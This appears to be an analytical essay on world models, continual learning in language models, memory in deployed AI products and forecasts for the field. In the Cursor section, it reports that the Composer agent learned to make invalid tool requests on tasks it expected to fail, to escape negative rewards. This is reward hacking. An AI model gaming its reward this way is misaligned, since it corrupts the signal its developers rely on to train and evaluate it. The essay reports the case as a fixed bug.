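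Their experiments with real video are more troubling for LeCun's principle that a system should keep what it can predict and discard the rest. In a collection of robot videos where the room, lighting and objects change from one episode to the next, the most predictable thing within an episode is the background. The encoder learned to represent the room but not the robot, and planning failed completely. What is easy to predict is not necessarily what matters. For example, a child who might run into the road is among the least predictable and most important things a driver can see.

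Zhang and colleagues fixed this by also training the system to infer the action that took place between two successive representations. The encoder then has to keep track of the robot. With this addition, a second level improved the plans, but they measured this only by comparing planned movements with an expert's recorded path. They have not yet tested whether the second level helps a physical robot that can react as it goes.

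*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains a single model both to predict results and to propose sensible actions, so the planner no longer starts from random guesses. Compared with earlier JEPAs, success rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks, and planning was 32 times faster. The model was competitive with established methods at copying demonstrated behavior, in simulation and on physical robots, but a replacement would ideally outperform them.

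There is also good evidence that predicting representations makes planning more robust. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) trained the same small predictor on top of several frozen video encoders and used each to plan in a robot simulator. When the researchers corrupted or partly covered the image, V-JEPA 2.1, which was trained to predict representations, completed 83 of 180 episodes. An encoder trained to match related inputs completed 12, and an encoder trained to reconstruct pixels completed one. Different developers built these encoders with different data, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

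Smaller world models are less robust. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) tested several models, including LeWorldModel, on a simulated block-pushing task. Even mild changes to features such as color, shape and background sharply reduced planning success for most models. The contrast suggests that V-JEPA's robustness comes partly from training on a huge variety of video, not only from its architecture.

### Worlds made of pixels

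Other companies are building the kind of generative world model that LeCun thinks will fail. Google's Genie 3 turns a written prompt into a photorealistic scene that a person or an AI agent can move through. World Labs' Marble makes explorable environments that could be useful for games, visual effects and robotics, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*. According to the same article, AMI was still doing research and had announced no product timeline, so the generative companies are ahead on products.

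Transformer reports that agents can stay in Genie 3's environments for only a few minutes, and can walk and jump but do little that is more complicated. World Labs has said that both its own interactive video model and Genie 3 show "what a viewer would see, not what is." For example, a city can look perfect from above but fall apart when someone tries to drive through it.

This limits what an agent can learn. If a locked door sometimes vanishes when the agent turns around, the best strategy in the simulation may be to turn around instead of finding the key. Errors like this are easier to find and fix in a narrow domain such as driving, where developers already use world models to train self-driving cars. A general simulator in which an agent could practice running a warehouse for a month would have to stay consistent for thousands of times longer than Genie 3 does.

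The line between the two approaches is also becoming less clear. In November 2026, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2, which takes a scene and a written action and produces a video of what might follow. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) explains that the model first predicts a change in an internal representation, as JEPA does, and then reconstructs the picture so that people can check the prediction against what really happens. JEPA produces no picture, which makes it fast but its mistakes harder to see. The university claims advanced results on several tests of physical understanding, which others can check because the model was released openly.

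### Whether text predictors build world models by themselves

If language models already form world models while learning to predict text, much of the case for replacing them disappears. The board game Othello suggests why they might. Each move can flip discs across the board, so whether a move is legal depends on the whole position. A network that has to predict legal moves from a list of earlier ones could memorize common sequences, but keeping track of the board would work better.

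In a 2022 experiment that Transformer describes, researchers trained an early GPT-style model on lists of Othello moves without giving it the board or the rules. The model developed an internal representation of the board and used it to play.

Researchers usually look for such a representation with a probe, a small second network trained to read something, such as the disc on each square, from the model's activity. A successful probe doesn't establish that the model represents the board, because a powerful probe might compute the board from traces of the moves. A stronger test is to change the activity so that it represents a different disc on one square. If the model's moves change to match, the model is using its representation of the board.

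The result refutes the claim that predicting sequences can never produce a world model. But Othello is an easy case, with 64 squares, complete information and rules that never change. A later study trained transformers on turn-by-turn driving directions in New York City, a task closer to real life. The models predicted the next turn almost flawlessly, but the map implied by their internal representations was full of nonsensical and physically impossible routes.

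A model can manage both because next-turn predictions test it mainly on ordinary routes. Suppose two routes lead to the same corner. A driver with a map knows it is the same place, with the same turns available, whichever way they came. A model that has learned each route separately could give perfect directions along both and still treat the corner as two different places. Nobody would notice until a closed street forced it to switch from one route to the other. This might not matter to someone who needs directions on a normal day, but it matters a great deal for an agent that has to plan in new situations.

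Other kinds of models share this problem. World Labs makes almost the same complaint about video generators, describing a city that looks right from above and fails at street level. JEPAs have a version of the problem too, since *stable-worldmodel* found that a model's prediction error was a poor guide to whether its plans succeeded. A system can predict well in familiar conditions without having a coherent model of the world, whether it predicts words, pixels or representations.

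The two sequence experiments also involved small, specialized models, and today's language models learn from far more varied data. Astra's simulation of one of the ARC-AGI-3 games is a world model by any ordinary definition, and a language model built it when it needed one. But the game was simple enough to describe in code, and nobody has shown a language model simulating a cluttered kitchen this way.

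### One insight or a scaling curve

Oliver Cameron, who co-founded the world model company Odyssey, told Transformer that current general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents." The comparison implies that developers already have roughly the right method and now need to scale it up, as happened between GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Cameron recently raised $310 million and has an interest in investors believing this, but he is also being fairly modest about his own industry's products.

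The published results partly support him. Assran and colleagues found that going from 2 million to 22 million videos raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1.0 percentage point, and that using a model over three times larger added another 1.5 points. On a test of predicting what a cook would do one second later, the larger model scored 38.0 and the smaller one 32.7. More scale helped every time, but the gain from eleven times as much video was modest.

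*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of each change in order, so readers can separate the effect of scale from that of new ideas. On a test of labeling every part of an image, the model's score rose from 22.2 to 47.9. Two changes to the training task account for 16.4 points of that gain, nearly two-thirds. More images added 2.2 points, a larger model added 5.7, and smaller adjustments added the rest. The first change to the training task also lowered accuracy at recognizing actions from 72.8% to 62.5%, and the second recovered most of the loss.

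Progress in world models so far seems to have come from a series of separate improvements rather than from a single insight or pure scaling. LeCun published the central idea in 2022, and researchers have since had to add better protection against collapse, a way to keep the robot in view, several levels of planning and a source of sensible actions. Each addition made the system noticeably better at something. A later idea may still matter far more than the others.

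World models also look more like a complement to language models than a successor. V-JEPA 2 can answer questions about videos, but only because Assran and colleagues connected its encoder to a language model. Zhang and colleagues suggest aligning the top level of their system with language so that people can state goals in words. None of the JEPA systems described here can write software or draft a contract, and LeCun has said the near-term uses are industrial, such as controlling factories and engines.

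The main obstacle to a rapid scale-up is probably data. Cameron's GPT-2 comparison is too favorable because OpenAI could train GPT-3 on text that people had already written. World models need first-person video of ordinary tasks, and start-ups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their heads. A thousand people filming eight hours a day would need about four months to record a million hours. Recording a hundred times as much in the same period would take 100,000 people, which is expensive, but the largest companies could afford it. Recordings of robots acting would be harder to collect because somebody has to build and operate the robots.

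## Experiments on memory and continual learning in language models

More video might teach a robot about kitchens in general, but not where its owner keeps the pans. The robot would have to learn that after its developers had frozen its weights. Researchers can study this kind of learning more easily in language models, by teaching a model something new and then checking what it has learned and forgotten.

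### Why new learning damages old skills

A neural network stores what it has learned in shared weights, so a change that corrects one answer can make another wrong. A tiny network can illustrate this. It multiplies each of its three inputs by a separate weight and adds the results. Its weights are (1, 1, 0), and it has already learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1, 0).

Suppose it now has to learn that the input (0, 1, 1) should give 5. At present it gives 1, which is 4 too low. A standard training rule is

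new weights = old weights − η × (output − target) × input,

where η controls the size of the step. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, use a more elaborate version of this rule in a memory system described below. If η is 0.5, the second and third weights each rise by 2, and the weights become (1, 3, 2). The new answer is now right, since 3 + 2 = 5. But the old input gives 4 instead of 2, because both facts rely on the second weight. A fact that relied only on the first weight would have survived. In a language model, most weights contribute to a great many skills, so almost any update has side effects.

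Replay, a remedy from the early 1990s, mixes old material into the training on new material. If the tiny network is trained on its old fact once more, the weights become (0, 2, 2). The old answer is right again, and the new one slips only to 4. Alternating between the two facts eventually produces weights that get both right. But as Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, the more experience a model has, the more material it has to rehearse.

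Another remedy penalizes changes to weights that matter for old skills. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, dates from 2017. In the tiny network, it would protect the first two weights and leave the third free, so training would settle on (1, 1, 4), which gets both facts right. This works well while the network has free weights. Once most weights matter for some old skill, a penalty strong enough to prevent forgetting also stops the network from learning.

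A third method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which is fine for small changes but would never turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that models trained with LoRA forget less than models trained the ordinary way, but also learn less.

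### Updating a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, looked for the equivalent of that free third weight in a real language model. They took a model with 1.3 billion parameters and replaced part of one middle layer with a memory of a million slots, each holding 1,024 numbers. For every token, the model looks up the slots that best match what it is processing and combines their contents. Their method, sparse memory fine-tuning, teaches the model a fact in three steps:

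1. The model reads a batch of paraphrases of the fact, and the software records which slots it uses.
2. The software ranks the slots, favoring those that this batch uses heavily and ordinary text rarely uses.
3. Training changes the contents of the top 500 slots and nothing else.

The ranking multiplies a slot's share of the batch's lookups by log(1,001/(n + 1)), where n is how many of 1,000 batches of ordinary text also use the slot. Suppose slot A accounts for 20 of the batch's 10,000 lookups, but 999 of the ordinary batches also use it. Its score is 0.002 × 0.001, or 0.000002. Slot B accounts for 10 lookups, but nine ordinary batches use it, so its score is 0.001 × 4.6, or 0.0046. The method would train slot B, which probably holds something specific to the fact, and leave slot A unchanged, since it may handle grammar.

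The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% when training could change every weight, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with the sparse method, although all three methods taught it the new facts about equally well. The model forgot more when the researchers trained every slot that the batch had used instead of only the selected ones.

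The model was not very strong at the old skill to begin with. It scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions in comparison runs that barely changed it. The new material was also all facts that a search tool could have looked up. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and say they would like a coding agent to improve by learning from its mistakes, but they had not tested that or any larger model.

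A follow-up from April 2026, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, makes the method more practical by adding memory layers to pretrained models. It reports little forgetting, whereas ordinary fine-tuning learned less and badly damaged the model's performance on grade-school math problems. A new way of ranking memory slots improved retention when the training signal was weak, but the balance between learning and forgetting still depended on the task.

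### Teaching twenty facts in a row

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a four-billion-parameter model 20 invented facts one at a time. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. They merged each update into the weights before teaching the next fact, so the changes accumulated. The test questions required the model to recite the facts and use them, for example by working out whether a Zorvathine flask could hold liquid nitrogen.

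By the end, the model could answer 46% of the questions about earlier facts if each lesson had used 24 varied examples, such as paraphrases, questions and consequences, but only 1% if each lesson had repeated the fact.

How well the model remembered a fact depended more on how the researchers taught later facts than on how thoroughly they had taught the original. After ten later lessons by repetition, the model could answer 8% or 9% of questions about the original fact, however they had taught it. After ten later lessons with varied examples, it could answer 44% to 48%.

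A language model sometimes kept a trace of a fact it could no longer use to answer questions. O'Neill and colleagues looked at facts taught by repetition about which the model later failed every question. The sentence stating such a fact typically still had 69% of the increase in log-probability that training had originally given it.

These results also show the limits of the three-weight example, in which keeping updates apart prevents all forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues tried a penalty that pushes each update away from the parts of the input that earlier updates had used. The penalty cut the measured overlap by more than half. Accuracy on the harder questions was 46.7% with it and 44.4% without it, a difference too small to establish an improvement. Researchers were still working on this problem in October 2026, when *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* appeared.

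Other researchers argue that models forget less when trained with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, in which they imitate answers that someone else has written. Lin and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Song Lai and colleagues whose title makes this claim, and O'Neill and colleagues cite a finding that models forget more when an update changes them more. That finding may help explain the claim. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which it was already fairly likely to produce, so reinforcing the good ones should usually change the model less than imitating unfamiliar wording.

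O'Neill and colleagues tested a related idea with distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's predictions. The teacher was the same model with the new fact in its prompt. When the student trained on answers the teacher had written, it later answered 13% of questions about earlier facts correctly. When it wrote its own answers and learned from the teacher's predictions at each word, it got 27% to 31% right. Supervised training on varied examples did better, at 46%. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning during use was the best method for keeping up with changing facts, but that noisy rewards could disrupt it.

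There are two reasons to be cautious about the 46%. First, a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote all the lessons. Researchers at MIT have tried to remove this kind of dependence with self-adapting language models, which write their own training examples and are rewarded when training on them improves their answers. Second, the original model could answer 91% of questions when the relevant fact was in its prompt, though the grading was slightly more lenient. Twenty sentences fit easily in a context window, and changing the weights is worthwhile only for material that is too long to fit there or that nobody can write down.

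### Memory that changes while the model reads

Google's Titans architecture, from December 2024, learns without a separate training session. According to Transformer, it runs a small memory network alongside a larger frozen model, and the memory network updates its own weights whenever something surprising happens. The training rule above shows how surprise can control the update, since an error of 4 changes the weights a lot and an error of 0 leaves them unchanged.

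Test-time training, which entrants to the ARC competitions used on one puzzle at a time, can also work on long documents. In the end-to-end version, the language model keeps learning to predict the next token as it reads. *Microfitting* (November 2026) proposes a version of test-time training that stores its results for reuse.

Behrouz and colleagues, who work mainly at Google, extended Titans in a model called Hope. They describe an ordinary transformer as having only two speeds. Its attention mechanism responds to every new token, while the layers that hold its long-term knowledge never change after training. Hope adds speeds in between. Its version of Titans adapts immediately, then passes its output through a series of blocks, some of which update often and others rarely. A slower block may still hold information that a faster one has lost.

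In one test, models had to learn two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from text in their prompts, and then translate both into English. An ordinary model lost most of what it had learned from the prompts. Hope with three extra levels of memory did nearly as well as the ordinary model did when the languages were learned separately. Hope also did best at sorting text into categories that were introduced in stages. But *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) warns that many researchers claim record results from this kind of test alone, and that success on it may not carry over to other problems.

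Hope was much worse than an ordinary transformer at finding one detail among several similar ones. In a 16,000-token text, it succeeded 14.8% of the time, compared with 8.2% for Titans and 61.4% for the transformer. A hybrid that kept the transformer's attention mechanism scored 60.8%. The new memory therefore looks more useful alongside attention than as a replacement for it.

When an investor asked Behrouz how far this work had brought the field toward continual learning, he said it might be enough but that he doubted it. Bing Liu told the publication Transformer that the idea already existed and that the model was probably just forgetting "a little bit less." He also pointed out that people still have to decide which parts of the model to update and when.

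### How to measure the gap

The best-known measure of the gap comes from a 2025 definition of general AI by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. According to the blog post *Continual Learning*, they grade AI systems on the abilities in a standard psychological model of human intelligence, and today's systems score essentially zero on long-term memory storage. *Continual Learning* concludes that nobody can predict when general AI will arrive, because there is no trend to extrapolate.

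That conclusion seems too strong. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 were also close to zero in March 2026 but were above 60% six months later. The zero score for memory also partly reflects companies' decision to freeze the weights. O'Neill and colleagues' results show that finer measurements can detect progress that a test of finished products misses.

Hendrycks and colleagues combine the scores with an ordinary average, so a system with perfect scores on nine of ten equally weighted abilities and no long-term memory would get 90%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, would give it zero. The post mentions a critic, Fourati, who proposes a different average that takes more account of how abilities depend on each other.

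The post also distinguishes storage from learning. A household robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week needs better storage, but it needs learning to work out that the plants by the window dry out faster and to water them more often. A talk published by AI Engineer argues that researchers aren't evaluating continual learning at all.

### Whether the field worked on the wrong problem

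In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen (2026) argues that researchers spent too long trying to prevent forgetting in small networks. He says bigger networks forget less, partly because different tasks change different weights, and that pretraining reduces forgetting further. Developers already train language models in several stages on very different data, which wouldn't work if each stage wiped out the last.

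Lampinen thinks language models still lack cumulative learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Language models have learned a huge number of tasks, but they don't learn an entirely new field as efficiently as that experience would suggest.

Lampinen may well be right about the goal, but his case that forgetting is mostly under control is less convincing. Developers choose the data for each training stage carefully and can mix in old material, whereas a model learning on the job would often get narrow data in whatever order it arrived. O'Neill and colleagues' model was also pretrained, yet 20 narrow lessons made nearly all the earlier facts unusable. Their model was small, so Lampinen could reply that a much bigger one would do better, but Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language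 models forget more. Settling this would take experiments that give models of several sizes the same lessons and tests.

Researchers who study continual learning have asked for such experiments. In October 2025, 23 of them attended a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. The seminar's report, *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, recommends finding out when scale alone reduces forgetting and when models need something more. It also calls it promising for models to learn quickly from their prompts and periodically train the useful parts of what they learn into their weights.

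The participants also wanted more realistic tests, such as adapting to one person over time. The computer scientist featured in Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Challenging AI to Learn Better* had already complained in 2022 that researchers kept copying each other's toy problems and reporting minor gains. Testing large models is also difficult because checking all of a model's knowledge can take more computation than updating it.

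Christopher Kanan argued at the seminar that the goal should be to maximize, for each unit of computing, both the skills a model retains and how much they help it learn new ones, rather than to minimize forgetting. Suppose one model never forgets anything but always needs 1,000 examples to learn a new software tool. Most employers would prefer a model that forgets a few old details but needs only ten examples by its hundredth tool.

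Some forgetting is even desirable. Martin Mundt described training language models on books spanning 250 years. Much of what the earlier books say was out of date by the time the later ones were written, so a model has to revise its knowledge as well as add to it.

The participants disagreed about whether forgetting is superficial. Lampinen cites studies in which a network's internal representations keep most of the information about an old task even when its answers on that task get worse. Gido van de Ven reported that the loss of this information looks small in absolute terms, but relative to how much the network had learned from the task, it is as severe as the decline in its answers. He also found that this loss slows later learning. If that holds for large language models, preventing forgetting and achieving cumulative learning are partly the same problem.

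### How large the steps have been

| Method | What changes | What drives the change | When | Largest model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse memory fine-tuning (Lin and colleagues) | 500 memory slots at a time | Predicting paraphrases of a fact | After each fact | 1.3 billion parameters | Old-skill score fell 11%, compared with 89% for full fine-tuning |
| Varied examples (O'Neill and colleagues) | Small added weights, then merged | Predicting 24 examples of a fact | After each fact | 4 billion for the 20-fact test | 46% on earlier facts, compared with 1% for repetition |
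| Distillation on the student's own answers (O'Neill and colleagues) | Same as above | Matching a teacher that sees the fact | After each fact | 4 billion | 27% to 31% on earlier facts |
| Titans, as tested by Behrouz and colleagues | A small memory network | Prediction error | While reading | 1.3 billion | 56.8% average on general language tests, compared with 53.4% for a transformer |
| Hope (Behrouz and colleagues) | Blocks that update at different speeds | Prediction error | While reading, at several rates | 8 billion | 58.0% on the same tests, at 1.3 billion |

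Published advances look incremental so far, though some of the steps are large. Progress among the architectures has been smooth: Behrouz and colleagues tested six other designs that scored between the transformer and Titans, and no gap between neighboring scores was bigger than 1.3 points. However, these tests measure general language ability rather than continual learning. The improvements from sparse memory and varied examples are much bigger, but the idea of using varied examples is not new. O'Neill and colleagues cite papers from 2023 onward that had already found them helpful.

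Combining methods does not always bring further gains. Hope improves on Titans by building on it, but the penalty for overlapping updates did not clearly improve O'Neill and colleagues' results. None of these papers combines sparse memory, lessons the model writes for itself and learning from its own answers. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that continual learning "is not a single capability," because entering a new field and keeping up with changing facts need different kinds of update. This counts against the idea that one insight will solve the whole problem.

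Even if researchers reduce forgetting gradually, users may see a sudden improvement, because the damage from each update compounds. A company that updated a model every day for a little under three years would make 1,000 updates. If each one destroyed 1% of the model's remaining old skills and nothing repaired them, almost none would be left at the end. At 0.1% per update, 37% would be left, and at 0.01%, about 90%. Researchers might therefore have to cut forgetting tenfold twice before customers saw a useless model become one that stayed reliable for the length of a contract. Occasional replay would weaken this effect by repairing some of the damage.

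The models in these experiments are all much smaller than the leading ones. The largest has eight billion parameters, while Transformer gives an estimate of a trillion for Gemini 3 Pro. The roboticist Chris Paxton said Hope seemed far from use on anything but "toy tasks." The Dagstuhl participants noted that academics can't afford to experiment at the largest scales. The companies that can afford it may publish mainly ideas they don't plan to use.

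Unpublished work could therefore be well ahead of the papers, and the rumors about Safe Superintelligence are impossible to check. But a company with a working method would have strong commercial reasons to release it, and customers would notice a model that kept getting better at their jobs. If the method were too expensive or unsafe to release, part of the problem would remain unsolved. So if a company is hiding a working method, it is more likely to have found it recently than years ago.

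### The forecast for 2026

Sholto Douglas predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way." By early December of that year, no leading laboratory appeared to have announced a model that reliably learns from its work by changing its weights. The experiments published that year mostly involved short lists of facts and small models. In October and November, researchers were still proposing new methods and trying to explain why models forget under the existing ones.

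The forecast was probably wrong by Patel's standard, which requires a model to learn a job as easily as a person does. This judgment is provisional because the year isn't over and Anthropic may have unpublished results. A model that keeps good notes might count as a satisfying solution by a looser standard, but Douglas presumably meant something better, since products that save notes already existed when he made his prediction.

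Amodei's vaguer claim, that the problem is easier than it looks, is harder to judge because he gave no date and Anthropic has not published the evidence he mentioned. The experiments support him to some extent, since fairly simple changes to which weights a model updates and what it trains on greatly reduced forgetting. But they don't show that models can build up skill over months of work. A clear success for either man would be a model that did a client's work better after six months than after one, even with its notes deleted.

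## Add-on memory or full retraining: what deployed systems show

The AI products on sale in 2026 make up for frozen weights mainly by storing information outside the model, for example in notes, and this is good enough for many jobs. Deleting the notes would show how much the model itself had learned, but customers have no reason to delete them. One company goes further and updates the weights of a coding model several times a day.

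### How products remember

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish adaptation that lasts one session, adaptation kept in an external store, and adaptation that changes the system's parameters. Most commercial memory features belong to the first two groups.

The simplest approach is to keep everything in the context window. Patel's June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* makes the case for this before arguing against it. Employers often say new staff take six months to become worth their cost, so a window that could hold six months of work might make weight updates unnecessary. At an illustrative 10,000 tokens an hour, the roughly 1,000 working hours in six months would produce 10 million tokens, at least five times what most leading models can take in at once. Models also tend to get worse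 as the window fills. Patel quotes Amodei's suggestion that this may happen because developers train models on shorter contexts than customers use.

Many products therefore summarize long sessions. A summary keeps the main decisions and the current state of the work, but loses details that looked unimportant when the model wrote it. It fails when one of those details matters later, such as a client's passing remark that she can't stand a particular song. Summaries can still help a lot. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with two settings, one of which was summarization.

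Note files carry information from one session to the next. They preserve facts and explicit instructions well, and people can read and correct them. They lose whatever the writer didn't notice or couldn't put into words, and one wrong note can cause errors in every later session. GPT-6 Astra scored lower on ARC-AGI-3 when it had to rely on its own brief notes, which gives a rough idea of how much notes lose, although those games last minutes rather than months.

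Once the notes outgrow the context window, the product has to search them, which is called retrieval. Retrieval can cover millions of documents without altering any of them, but it misses connections between documents it doesn't fetch together. Suppose one email says a client is launching in Japan in May, and another says its lawyers have cleared the music only for Europe. An editor who remembers both will see the problem, but a search for "launch video schedule" may find only the first. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that stored content can bias later retrieval and so reinforce itself.

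A stored skill is a written procedure, sometimes with software attached, that an agent loads when needed. It saves the agent from working out the same method again, but it helps only on tasks that suit the method. For example, the strategies in the Duke University harness for ARC-AGI-3 greatly improved results on one game but had no effect on another.

Fine-tuning a separate copy of the model for each client can capture habits that nobody has written down. Datawizz (2026), a company that sells tools for this, describes a customer support model that learns which wording staff prefer from their edits to its suggested replies. A ticket that a customer reopens counts as evidence against the answer. But the training can weaken other skills, and the client has to repeat it after moving to a newer base model, although the old data may still be usable. Datawizz lists noisy signals, overfitting to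 recent traffic and regressions among the known problems. Its announcement includes no measured results.

The most familiar remedy is to replace the model with a new version. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model behind its Copilot code suggestions had a 12% higher acceptance rate, and developers accepted and kept 20% more of the characters it suggested. A new version can include lessons from millions of users, but it has no memory of any particular user. Anything that happens after its training ends can't be included until the next release.

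### A model that learns from its users every few hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has cut that wait to hours. It began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

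0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Training nudges the weights θ in the direction

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s, θ)],

where s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, π is the probability the model gave that action, and R is the reward. Actions that earned a positive reward become more likely and those that earned a negative one become less likely. The formula holds only for actions that the current model took, so Cursor has to release each version to users before it can train the next. In September 2025 a round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

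The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted roughly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and most of the improvement came from leaving out bad suggestions.

By March 2026 Cursor was doing something similar with Composer, an agent that reads, writes and runs code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

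1. Programmers work with the current version, and Cursor's software turns billions of tokens of their interactions into rewards.
2. Training uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights.
3. The new version takes a set of tests, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse at anything they cover.
4. If it passes, Cursor releases it and starts again.

A cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison between versions, the updated Composer's code was 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's project, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how many cycles they took.

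The cycle also depends on getting the rewards right. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for them. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

This meets the standard for continual learning in Byrnes's post but falls well short of what Patel wants. All users share one set of weights, so Composer learns what programmers in general prefer, not how one company organizes its files. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions for particular organizations. They say Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Few jobs provide so much feedback that quickly from people who can recognize good work.

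Composer is also a specialist. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the engineers who built it argue that a model's weights have finite capacity, and that devoting all of it to software engineering in Cursor makes the model better and cheaper to run. It matters little if such a model forgets how to write poetry, so Composer's success is little evidence of whether a general model could learn this way without losing its other skills.

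### Whether to attach, retrain or start again

Zhang (2026), in *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, thinks researchers can get much further by building around existing models. He believes today's models are "severely underutilized" and that it has never been easier to produce record-setting systems without expensive training. He proposes letting a model call itself from inside a programming session. It could then, for example, divide a text too long for its context window among several calls and combine the answers. He presents his larger prediction as intuition, and the essay offers no measurements.

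Patel doubts that stored context is enough. He argues that compressing what they learn helps people generalize, and that a store that keeps growing with every user will become unmanageable. He also considers the present arrangement wasteful, since by his estimate 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing goes to serving customers and does almost nothing to improve the model. His comparison with people isn't decisive, because an AI system could learn well in some other way. His point about waste is stronger, and Cursor has shown that a company can recover at least some of the information from serving customers.

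Others favor a modest change in training. Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin of the start-up Engram, interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, expect notes and retrieval to remain useful, but they think companies should also apply the training methods that made models good at mathematics and code to each organization's own material. They have a commercial interest in this idea, though Lin also led the research on sparse memory described earlier. Composer supports their view in one respect, because Cursor did not need to design a new kind of model. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot had released openly, and the result rivals Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at software engineering for a fraction of the price.

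Byrnes thinks the deepest kind of learning needs a different algorithm from the start. Composer does not refute this view, because it learns from programmers who already know what good code looks like, and his doubt is about language models that have only each other to learn from. Richard Sutton also favors starting over. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he and his former student Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us."

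Evidence from the deployed systems suggests that a modest change may be enough for skills that people can judge quickly. It has little bearing on Byrnes's kind of learning, since none of these systems is designed for it.

### One insight by three routes

Where the ingredient has to be added affects how quickly it can spread. Suppose that on January 4, 2027, researchers discover a reliable way to decide which experiences are worth keeping and how to use them later. The table follows this discovery along three routes, using assumed durations for illustration.

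| Route | Assumptions | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Add-on to existing models | Four weeks to build and test, two weeks to release | In wide use by February 15, 2027 |
| Retrained language model | Two months of small trials, four months of training, two months of safety tests | Released in early September 2027 |
| New architecture | Starts with a thousandth of the leading models' training compute, which then grows tenfold every six months while theirs grows tenfold every two years | Level with the leading models in January 2029 |

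The last date assumes that both kinds of system perform equally well for the same amount of compute. The new architecture starts three factors of ten behind in compute. It gains two a year while the leading models gain half of one, so the gap shrinks by 1.5 a year and closes after two years. If the new architecture needed only a tenth as much compute for the same performance, it would catch up in 16 months, in May 2028. If its developers could scale it only tenfold a year, it would take until January 2033. Computing power that companies already own could shorten the wait.

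The route also affects how large the change is. An add-on can reach every running copy within weeks, but it can help only as far as the existing model can use it. Even a perfect add-on would arrive without experience of the workplace, so an agent that started with a new client on February 15 would not have six months of it until August. Copies could pool what they learned, as in effect happens across Composer's users, but many clients would refuse to share confidential material. General skills could therefore improve quickly while knowledge of each workplace grew at closer to the speed of the work.

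A new architecture might have the largest effect in the end, but researchers would have a long time to see it coming, though other people might not. In the example, the new system's compute grows from a tenth of the leading models' to the same amount in the last eight months. A customer who looked only at the best available product would see no sign of it for two years and then a rapid change.

### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

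Systems without the ingredient have already done work that would once have seemed to require it. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate all of Bun, a widely used tool he created for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The program had more than 535,000 lines, and the translation took 11 days. Sumner was tired of fixing memory errors one at a time, and Rust rejects many such errors before a program can run.

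In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes spending about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, which Claude then wrote up as a guide. Other instances of Claude went through the code and recorded how long the program needed each piece of data in memory. Later instances worked from the guide and these records. After a trial on three files, Sumner started on all 1,448. One instance translated each file, and two more looked for reasons the translation was wrong.

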